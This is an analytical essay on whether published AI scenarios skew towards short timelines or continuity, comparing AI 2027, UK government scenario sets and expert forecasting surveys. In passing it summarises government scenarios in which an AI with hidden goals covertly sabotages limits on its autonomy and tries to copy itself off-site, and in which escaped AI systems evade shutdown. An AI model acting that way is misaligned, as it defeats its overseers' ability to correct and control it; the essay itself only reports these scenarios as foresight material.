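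When a reader objected that setting a story in the most likely year felt disingenuous, a co-author replied that any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was fine if the team was open about it. *AI 2027* seems to meet that standard, as the end of 2027 is at the 19th percentile in the table above. A reader at Astral Codex Ten quotes a 2026 estimate by Scott Alexander of a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a contributor to the project volunteered that they didn't expect things to go so fast either, and gave a median in the second half of 2028.

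But on the invented figures, the co-author's standard would treat a story set in any year from 2027 to 2045 as equally honest, so it can't explain why authors end up at the early end. The co-author gave two reasons for the early date in *AI 2027*. The team wanted the story to represent one person's view, Kokotajlo's. The co-author had also given some weight to warning people that drastic change could come very soon, which concerns the story's effect on readers rather than what is likely.

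### Writing for the least prepared case

Some defenders justify short-timeline scenarios by their purpose alone, since a short timeline would leave the least time to react. The most developed version of this argument is about where people should direct their work, but it applies readily to scenarios. It came from a researcher who gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

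His main claim is that effort achieves more if timelines are short. Few people work on the problem now, so each person makes more difference. Someone planning for 2028 can assume today's companies, governments and technology, but would have to guess at those of 2038. He also thinks AGI is more dangerous if it arrives soon, and that most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes late, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if it comes early.

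His opponents dispute this last point. By 2035 the White House could have changed hands twice, a crash could have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and China could have overtaken the West in making chips. Advice drawn from a 2027 story could be useless in that world. Slow projects also lose less of their value than people assume. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. A long-timeline scenario might help someone decide whether to start such a project, but few exist.

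Leverage could still justify considerable imbalance. The invented benchmark used earlier gave the short branch a 20 per cent probability. If a short-branch scenario does three times as much good per point of probability as any other, the short branch should get 60 parts out of 140, or 43 per cent of all scenarios, which is almost exactly its share in that example. To justify the branch's 70 per cent share of readers, a short-branch scenario would have to do more than nine times as much good.

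The best objection is that short timelines may deserve extra attention, but they get it for other reasons. Early dates spread because they are surprising and alarming, and would do so even if nobody could act on them. A sensible weighting would therefore remove the whole effect of that advantage first, then add weight for leverage. The existing bias is unlikely to be the right size, or even the right order of magnitude.

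Suppose the short branch starts with 20 per cent of the total weight, the filters already multiply its weight relative to the alternatives by four, and leverage justifies multiplying it by three. A reader who applies the leverage without removing the bias multiplies the weight by twelve, which gives the short branch 75 per cent of the total. A reader who removes the bias first gives it 43 per cent.

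The person this objection was addressed to largely agreed with it. He said more coverage of longer timelines would be worth having, and that he would be glad to help people write something like *AI 2027* for a later date. He also thinks there is very little hope of handling AGI well if it arrives in under five years, and a good deal more if it takes five to fifteen. If he is right, the medium branch has the most leverage, and the purpose argument favours scenarios set in the 2030s. Much of the argument depends on whether anyone could act in time, and defenders of short-branch scenarios disagree about that.

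Lifland applies similar reasoning to the speed of take-off. By 2026 his median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one in five chance of ten years or more. In *AI 2027* it takes about a year. He regards slow take-offs as plausible but less pressing, because people can respond to them later, and says that some are harder to analyse. That difficulty explains why people write few slow scenarios, but it doesn't make them less necessary. Waiting works only if people recognise a slow take-off while it is happening and the useful preparations don't take long.

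*AI 2027* can't rely much on its purpose as a defence, because its team says that it is aiming for accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation. Saying that 2027 is the most important year to prepare for doesn't answer the question of whether 2027 is likely.

### Slower scenarios by safety authors

The safety community has written some slower scenarios since 2025, which weakens the charge. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, Romeo Dean (writing as romeo, 2025) describes what he calls his mainline scenario, in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2032. Until then, AI companies compete for customers, who bring in money and training data. By late 2028 the top four earn AI revenue equal to about 1 per cent of world GDP, and American unemployment has risen only from 4 to 5 per cent. By 2032 unemployment is between 7 and 8 per cent and AI is the country's biggest political issue.

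The story then splits according to the speed of take-off. On the fast branch, AI invents a far more efficient way of learning and becomes superintelligent within months, and the United States loses control of it. On the slow branch, progress depends on data from the real world, superintelligence is about 18 months away, and China wins because it has built more robots. Dean says he matched each outcome to a take-off speed based on how he expects that speed to affect the race, and that he doesn't think China is inherently better at keeping AI under control.

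Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* adds to the range of scenarios, since 2032 was seven years off when he wrote it, which puts it closer to the medium branch than the short one. It also describes two speeds of take-off, which *AI 2027* does not. But counting documents would give the two equal weight, even though Dean wrote his on three Sundays and warns that it is not very well researched, while *AI 2027* took more than a year, with several people working on it full time.

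*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's next big scenario, places superintelligence thirteen years later than *AI 2027* did. Most of the delay comes from a deal within the scenario rather than a corrected forecast. In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The deal requires AI companies to make their research public and lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* presents the scenario primarily as a recommendation, but presents the deal's effects as predictions. Axios' *First look* (2026) accordingly covered it as a proposal to slow AI down.

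*AI 2040* is a short-timeline scenario despite the late date in its title. Its authors think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years unless somebody stops them, and the scenario shows what people could do in that situation. It doesn't cover what happens if AI turns out to be difficult to build and nobody needs to slow it down.

The Centre for Future Generations, which is outside the safety community, includes a plateau in its set of scenarios. In that scenario, models still make basic reasoning errors and run short of data in 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe builds small, cheap systems adapted to local languages. The Centre consulted the *AI 2027* team informally while preparing the set, so the two communities talk to each other. But the Centre is a foresight organisation that takes advanced AI seriously, and its plateau is little evidence of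 what the safety community writes on its own.

The *AI 2027* team tried to get other people to write alternative scenarios and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones, so it wasn't trying to keep rival futures out. Lifland told AXRP that some people submitted scenarios, but that they were less exciting than the team had hoped. This suggests that a modest prize isn't enough to produce a long-timeline scenario as good as *AI 2027*, which may require paying someone for a year.

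Even if every author is sincere, their scenarios can be out of proportion to their own beliefs. If ten authors all hold the invented distribution above, and each writes one story set in the year they think most likely, all ten stories take place in 2027. If the short branch runs to the end of 2029, these authors give it a probability of 39 per cent but set all their stories in it. It is therefore over-represented by a factor of 2.6, even measured against the authors' own beliefs, which are the benchmark most favourable to them. In a proportionate collection, about six of the ten stories would be set after 2029, in years that each author thinks less likely than 2027. Kokotajlo's record is good evidence that an author can write a short-branch scenario in good faith, but it can't show that the community's scenarios as a whole are in proportion. A proportionate collection would probably need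 somebody to coordinate it.

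## The case that government and consultancy foresight leans towards continuity

Unlike independent authors, who don't coordinate, a government foresight unit chooses its scenarios as a set, so it can avoid publishing five stories that all take place in the same year. Critics object that this selection leans towards continuity, because a scenario published under a government's name has to satisfy many officials and be useful to other departments.

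Britain is a good place to test this. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on science, has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, one made in 2023 and one in 2026, and has explained how it developed them.

### How official scenarios could end up close to the present

The Government Office for Science wants its 2026 scenarios to serve as a shared baseline for the whole of government. Thirteen departments and agencies took part in the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Justice, and 16 outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice. If each of the 13 independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting a disturbing passage softened, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 49 per cent. This calculation illustrates how pressure to soften the scenarios could build up, but it is not evidence that it did, because the office describes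 workshops and peer review, not vetoes.

Political caution shows in some of the wording. The office states in its annex of evidence that Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but the scenarios themselves mention only "conflict in East Asia" and disruption in "strategically important regions". They still include uncomfortable outcomes. In one scenario, most of the profits from AI go abroad while British unemployment reaches recession levels, and in another Britain loses much of its influence in the world. The document's opening disclaimer that it is not a statement of policy probably made these outcomes easier to include.

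The written rules of British foresight work against continuity. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first of the two sets, GO-Science required scenarios to be "stretching", sometimes uncomfortable, and different from what policymakers regard as business as usual. It also assumed that the UK government would do nothing new about AI, so that departments could test policies against each future. Because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need government action, it deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. A critic who says this process favours reassuring futures has to argue that unwritten pressures outweigh the written rules.

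One such pressure comes from the people who will use the scenarios. The Government Office for Science suggests that readers start by asking how their team would meet its objectives in each future, which assumes that the team and its objectives still exist. The pressure is stronger on consultancies because clients are paying for advice they can use. A retailer can plan for a scenario in which its competitors automate their warehouses by 2030, but a consultant has very little to recommend to a retailer if AI outperforms every expert by 2029 and is secretly resisting human control. Consultants who want to be hired again therefore have a reason to describe futures in which the client's choices still matter. This pressure favours social continuity much more than trend continuity, because AI can improve at any speed in these futures as long as firms, customers and contracts survive.

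A fixed horizon also limits what a set can contain. If every scenario ends in 2030, a future in which AGI arrives in 2033 looks much the same as one in which it arrives in 2060, so the medium and long branches merge. Large events also tend to fall near the end. In the 2026 set, progress slows after 2028 in the slow scenarios, and AI outperforms human experts from 2029 in the fastest one, which leaves only a year or two for the consequences. The possibility that the AI in the fastest scenario threatens human survival comes up only in a short "outlook to 2040" after the main scenario.

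Risk planning has much tighter limits. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The horizon probably matters more than the likelihood floor. A 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the floor. But the two-year rule would exclude the government's own scenario, however likely officials thought it was, because a take-off beginning in 2029 was more than two years away in June 2026. Mengesha and the co-authors all belong to an AI governance group and are proposing a rival method, so they have an interest in finding fault with the existing one, but the two limits are specific enough for others to check.

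The same authors give two precedents from outside AI. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them. The influenza case supports the charge of continuity fairly well, because officials had planned for a familiar kind of pandemic. The American case shows a lean towards dramatic events instead, presumably because the attacks of September 2001 were still recent. Both fit a slightly different claim, that official planners over-represent whatever their institutions already take seriously. If that is right, a serious AI accident could push government scenarios away from continuity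 quite quickly.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The first British set started from 27 uncertain factors, grouped under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. Each heading had two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that answer requests under human supervision, and the high extreme was "initial AGI" that improves itself and sets its own goals. Two outcomes for each of the five headings make 32 combinations.

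To narrow down the 32 possible futures, the team tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four possible combinations of outcomes, so there were 40 pairings to judge. Rejecting one pairing removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways. Thirteen futures remained, and rejecting as few as four pairings can be enough to get from 32 to 13. A set made this way depends heavily on a few judgements about which outcomes can occur together.

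Some of those judgements were based on conditions in 2023. The experts paired low international cooperation with unsafe AI partly because they saw both at the time. They also expected large companies to own the most capable AI, and safety to lag behind capability. These views are reasonable, but they extend the patterns of 2023 to 2030, and a future that breaks with those patterns may seem incoherent just because it is new. This could bias a set of scenarios towards continuity even if the officials involved felt no pressure to please anyone.

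In this case it did not decide the outcome. One of the final five scenarios combined the highest capability score with completely open access, contrary to the experts' expectations. Another combined the highest capability score with fairly good safety.

The experts then voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote these up as full narratives. Over 70 experts contributed in all, but they worked quickly because the results had to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

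Choosing scenarios for diversity works against continuity, but requiring them to be plausible favours it. GO-Science counted a scenario as plausible if the experts "generally felt" that it could happen. A future that a third of experts think likely and the rest think impossible would struggle to pass this test, while one that everybody thinks possible but unlikely would pass. The AGI scenario survived a split of this kind, with some experts considering it implausible by 2030 and others thinking it worth planning for. The team gave superintelligence no scenario of its own and listed it as a "wildcard", a shock that is possible but not likely by 2030.

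Mengesha and colleagues avoid this narrowing by keeping every combination. They consider four kinds of crisis and divide each kind by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended. They then look for a scenario to fill each of the eight resulting slots per kind. They still use judgement in choosing the questions, but readers can see that choice from the start. When several scenarios fit the same slot, they choose the most severe, so their collection leans towards catastrophe by design.

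### What changed between 2023 and 2026

For the second set, the Government Office for Science kept the earlier method and many of the themes but rewrote every scenario. It also treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, which raised the total to six. The changes appear in its comparison of the two sets and in the published scores, which run from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability | Other changes |
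|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | Use falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | More on the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 | Use rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | Safety falls from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Merged into Take-Off | – | Augmented Growth (capability 3) takes its place |

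The average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6 between the two sets of scenarios, but the office had also redefined the scale so that both ends described more capable AI. A score of 1 in the first set meant AI that had improved only gradually since 2023, whereas in the second it means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. A score of 5 used to mean an early form of AGI and now means AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. The lower average therefore doesn't show that British officials had become more cautious.

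By June 2026, AI had already advanced beyond the slowest of the 2023 scenarios, AI Disappoints. In that scenario, the AI of 2030 struggles with complex reasoning, usually needs close supervision and works semi-autonomously only for the few organisations that have overcome the practical barriers. The office was by then describing existing systems that worked with high autonomy and beat experts in certain fields. It replaced the scenario with Slow Burn because it judged that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer.

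Events passing the lowest of five scenarios doesn't make the set a failed forecast, because every set needs a low end. The evidence of a lean towards continuity would be much stronger if events had also passed the middle scenarios, or if the office had had to raise its range in several consecutive editions. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved its dates later, and this revision moved the government's range up. Each change went in the direction that critics of that community would predict, although a single revision can't settle much.

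Slow publication made matters worse. The first set was dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, when the "turning points in 2025" that it imagined were due. Delays like this make a scenario seem tamer than its writers intended, especially in a fast-moving field. This usually affects an official report that goes through several rounds of review more than a blog post.

The AGI scenario changed the most. In Knife Edge, a company launches a service "badged as AGI" and nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. Few people lose their jobs on balance, and some employers introduce shorter working weeks. In Take-Off, the leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and controls critical systems. Unemployment rises above recession levels. A leaked memo reports that the system may have tried to copy itself to an outside server,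 a detail that would fit in *AI 2027*. A government published this under its own name, so political acceptability cannot be a very tight constraint.

The office tried to make its scenarios more balanced but made them less so. It added "balanced" to its list of principles and introduced Augmented Growth to give a more even picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario AI progress continues, the economy booms, many new jobs appear and allied countries agree on safety standards. Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which anyone can download highly capable agents and terrorists are using them to develop biological weapons. The office merged that earlier scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped, which reduced the number of scenarios with the highest capability from two to one. The set also lost its only future in which the most powerful AI is open to all. Models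 are widely available in Open Frontier, but AI progress has slowed.

Augmented Growth fits awkwardly with the rule against including new British policy, because its safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. The experts of 2023 had thought that good outcomes would require government action, and the good outcome added in 2026 seems to contain some. Such a scenario may well be useful to a department that wants to know what success would look like. But a set of five that must include a good scenario will include one whether its chance is 5 per cent or 50, so a balance of good and bad futures doesn't show which are likely.

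### How much continuity the 2026 set contains

AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios in the 2026 set, continues in two and takes off in one. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each as outside its scope, so readers cannot tell from the document alone whether one take-off in five is too many or too few. The document does describe the scenarios in enough detail to sort them in other ways.

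| 2026 scenario | AI progress to 2030 | AGI by the office's glossary | Pace of adoption | Growth and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | No | Like electrification | Minimal extra growth, limited job losses |
| Open Frontier | Slows | No | Like the internet | Some extra growth, layoffs in exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Yes | Like smartphones | Boom, stable unemployment |
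| Transformation Economy | Continues | Yes | Without precedent | Weaker growth, recession-level unemployment |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Yes | Without precedent | Rapid growth, unemployment above recession levels |

The glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks in both scenarios where progress merely continues, so with Take-Off, three of the five scenarios contain AGI by 2030 under that definition. The invented benchmark used earlier gave early AGI a 20 per cent probability, so a 60 per cent share over-represents it by a factor of three. The office also cites a stricter definition, under which AGI can do any cognitive task that a person can. Only Take-Off comes close to that, so the share falls to 20 per cent, which matches the benchmark. Measured against that benchmark, the set does not under-represent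 early AGI under either definition. A reader who gives early AGI a 60 per cent chance could still object that the set under-represents it under the stricter one.

The set has no scenario for the most continuous future, in which AI progress stops soon. Even the lowest capability score implies AI well beyond that of 2026.

A critic can still argue that the middle scenarios are slower than their label suggests. The office cites METR's finding that the length of software task AI could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. Elsewhere the office gives a doubling time of about seven months. A working month is around 160 hours, a little under four doublings from 12, so AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. In the scenarios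 where progress continues, AI completes tasks of "a month or longer" by 2030 or from 2029 onwards, which is up to a couple of years behind even the slower trend.

The slow scenarios look even slower because their AI completes coding tasks that would take an experienced person days, while the office mentions early signs in 2026 of systems managing tasks that take weeks.

METR's figures come from structured software tasks at partial reliability, while the scenarios describe a much wider range of work, much of it messier and harder to check. The office says the scenarios do not extrapolate from any single benchmark. The comparison is therefore a reason to suspect that the scenarios are cautious about capabilities, but it doesn't establish that they are, particularly as "or longer" could mean much more than a month.

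The charge is strongest on social continuity. The office compares the pace at which firms adopt AI to that of electrification in Slow Burn, the internet in Open Frontier and smartphones in Augmented Growth, so three of the five scenarios stay within the range of past experience. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet the economy might grow by at most a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. Even in Take-Off, where AI compresses decades of scientific discovery into years, growth by 2030 matches the post-war boom, and it might become unprecedented only in the outlook to 2040.

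These figures may be right. The scenarios include shortages of computing power, clinical trials that remain a bottleneck even at unprecedented speed and, in Transformation Economy, unemployed people who spend less. Economists who expect technical progress to change the economy slowly would not find these scenarios strange. But none of them has output growing before 2030 at a rate no country has seen, the kind of break that *AI 2027* expects fast AI progress to bring soon afterwards.

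A scenario can be turbulent even when progress and adoption are slow. In Open Frontier, AI systems that have escaped their operators gather resources, coordinate large numbers of copies and evade attempts to shut them down. Classing Open Frontier as continuity because progress slows would ignore most of what happens in it.

### What departments do with the scenarios

Users of a published set of scenarios may work with only part of its range. The one detailed example in the 2026 document comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It then extended the three faster scenarios further into the future to test the health system under more extreme conditions. This counts against the idea that government departments generally want reassuring futures.

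But the department changed what some of the uncertainties meant. In the original framework, security concerns whether AI stays under control and does what people intend. In the department's version, it concerns whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive. The hidden goals of the system in Take-Off do not fit that definition well. The department said the important question for health care was how the UK would use, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether it would exist. This is a sensible question for a health department, but it keeps the fast progress and plays down the loss of control. The scenarios were then checked for credibility in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others, which was another point at which unfamiliar ideas could be dropped.

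Mengesha and colleagues compared their own collection of crises with the five British scenarios and found that every crisis was possible in at least two of them, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. So the official scenarios allow for the emergencies that worry people outside government, including loss of control over AI and an extreme concentration of power. The gaps they identify are that the national risk register treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than a possible emergency in itself, and that the scenarios describe possible worlds without working out what the government would have to be able to do in them.

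The researchers listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against each scenario. In most cases they judged that the government could not act in time without specific preparation. Existing institutions seemed able to absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, but not a loss of control or a seizure of power. The researchers did the ratings themselves, at most twice for each item, and call the results preliminary. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if institutions prepare best for crises like those they have already handled.

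### The OECD, Canadian and business sets

There is no list of official scenario sets from which to draw a fair sample, so other examples can only show what is possible. The OECD set of February 2026 covers a wider range of AI progress than the British one, from a stall, which the British set lacks, to an acceleration. As an intergovernmental body, the OECD needs agreement among even more parties than a national government does, and its scenarios are spread evenly across that range.

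The two sets are not independent, however. The OECD set's lead author, Hamish Hobbs, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British one, and the Government Office for Science cites his paper. A fast scenario in both sets therefore counts for less than it would if two unconnected teams had each come up with one.

CIGI, a think tank, ran a 2025 exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Officials could spend a day discussing alarming futures without having to endorse them, because CIGI published the results under its own name. It advised dealing with the most challenging scenarios immediately, which does not favour business as usual. If political acceptability is what restrains government scenarios, joint exercises should regularly produce more disruptive futures than governments publish alone. The British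 Take-Off scenario suggests that the difference may be smaller than critics assume.

The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs are closer to what a company might commission. Their second axis, the readiness of workers, matters in every future. If AI took off and did nearly all jobs better than people, skills would matter much less, and the two scenarios with faster AI progress would start to look alike. The grid would then not serve its main purpose, which is to produce four distinct futures. A team that expected very rapid progress could therefore end up describing a good deal of social continuity simply because it chose a second axis that employers can influence.

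Consultancies have a strong reason to choose the same kind of axes, since their clients want to know what to do about training, investment or suppliers. The lean towards continuity is harder to test in consultancies than in governments because much of consultancies' scenario work belongs to clients and stays private. A fair test would compare the scenarios a consultancy publishes under its own name with those it prepares for clients in the same year. If clients' wishes cause the lean, the private scenarios should include fewer futures in which the client's business disappears. Consultants can leave out such a future for commercial reasons without thinking it unlikely, so its absence is weak evidence of what they expect.

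## Whether selection or knowledge explains the gap between communities

The *AI 2027* team now expects AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027, while the median expert on a large forecasting panel expects AGI in 2050. The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. Either the safety community attracted people who already expected AGI soon, or its members have learnt something that others haven't.

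The explanation helps decide which forecasts to use as a benchmark. If the community's early dates come from knowledge, its own forecasts are a better guide than a wide survey, and a collection full of short-branch scenarios may be in proportion; the survey is better if the dates come from selection. The two explanations can both be partly true. Someone might join because they are unusually optimistic about AI progress, then learn things that justify some of that optimism.

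### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ on more than whether people hold early dates before they join. If selection explains the gap, people's dates should depend little on how much technical information they can see, and their forecasts should mostly turn out too early. If knowledge explains it, people with better access should give earlier dates, and outsiders should move toward those dates as the evidence becomes public. AI Impacts points out that if a group's early dates don't come from bias, the group must have additional information, which would be worth looking for.

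Comparing groups at a single moment can't settle whether selection or knowledge explains the gap, but it offers some hints. In the MIRI dataset, futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, although they presumably know less about how to build AI. That favours selection, but the dataset included only six futurists. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If information alone determined people's timelines, these people should agree more than they do.

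The heads of AI companies are the best example for the knowledge explanation. They have a financial reason to predict AGI soon, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says they have been too optimistic in the past. But it also ranks them among the most accurate about recent progress, and they can see the next generation of systems before outsiders do.

### What AI researchers expect

For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them that way. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. 80,000 Hours puts the 25 per cent point in the early 2030s, so the chance by 2030 was between 10 and 25 per cent. The invented benchmark used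 earlier, which gave the short branch 20 per cent, is therefore not far from what researchers thought in 2023.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the new even-odds date as 2042. The date in the 2016 round was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Some of this shift could come from new people entering a booming field, because AI Impacts surveys whoever has published recently in each round.

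Non-response is a bigger problem in the new round, in which about 10 per cent of recipients replied, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and had 1,580 responses left after removing people invited by mistake. At a 10 per cent response rate, non-respondents have nine times as much weight in the true average as respondents. If 20 per cent of respondents expected such machines by 2030 but only 10 per cent of non-respondents did, the true figure would be 11 per cent.

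Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection in their 2023 survey by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the survey. These checks are reassuring, but the opinions of people who never replied remain unknown.

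The sample probably also underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts draws on. A wide survey reduces the influence of people who chose to work on AGI because they expected it soon. But it misses many of the people who have seen the newest systems, so it can't neutrally test whether they know something others don't.

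Wording alone can shift the date as much as the choice of group does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to give years for fixed probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. The even-odds date was 17 years away for the first half and 34 years away for the second. The gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations also persisted in the 2024 round, with dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The 2023 answers about AI research are even harder to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours, the median researcher thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, only four years before the even-odds date for machines that do everything better than people.

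Under a looser definition of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, states that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. The sample is too small to be a good benchmark, but it shows that a forecast date means little unless AGI is defined.

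### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

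Quoting only those two dates makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying the 80 per cent chance by 50 per cent gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and the experts' unconditional even-odds date would be in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is rough, but the difference is large. The same arithmetic gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so the panel's probability for the short branch must be well below that. Short-branch scenarios are much more over-represented relative to the panel's forecasts than relative to the 2023 survey.

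But the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as the human. Requiring success in every occupation makes the standard much harder to meet. If AI had a 99 per cent chance of meeting it in each of 100 occupations, and the results were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of meeting it in all of them.

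AI could therefore automate AI research some time before it met this panel's definition of AGI. But the definition can't explain the whole gap, because someone who expects a take-off in 2027 would also expect AI to pass the panel's test within a few years.

### What four months of argument changed

If people who expect AGI early know something that others don't, they should be able to persuade others by explaining it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gave them a good opportunity to do so. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks spent four months making forecasts, debating them in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. For long-range questions, whose answers nobody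 could check yet, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

On one question, participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a difficult two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and quickly learn a classic video game. After all the discussion, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Far fewer than 169 people answered it, including only nine AI specialists.

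The spread of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38 per cent over the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35 per cent. The superforecasters ended at a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The AI specialists ended at 9 per cent, though only five of them answered.

This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, that insiders have facts they can easily pass on. But some of what they know may come from working with AI systems and be hard to put into an argument. Reciprocal scoring also gives people little reason to adopt a minority view, even if it persuades them.

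Continued disagreement doesn't show that either side is unreasonable. Suppose one forecaster starts with a 1 per cent chance that AGI is near and another with 50 per cent, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is near. The first should move to about 3 per cent and the second to 75 per cent. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to about 72.

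Some teams argued for earlier dates on the grounds that people who have thought a lot about timelines tend to have shorter ones. This is good evidence only if the thinking led those people to their shorter timelines.

The superforecasters also gave inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, about 26 per cent of them thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, but about 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years. So some of the apparent gap between groups may reflect how people interpreted the questions.

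In the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, reversing the earlier order. The definitions and the experts had changed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A better comparison comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half.

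The same people answered both times, so new respondents can't explain this shift. The generalists seem to have been learning something the experts had noticed earlier, although both groups could also have been following a change in public mood.

### Forecasts that have come due

AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in around 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025, but 80,000 Hours judges that AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The panel's median expert forecast a score of 14 per cent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but an AI system later scored 33 per cent.

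The panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

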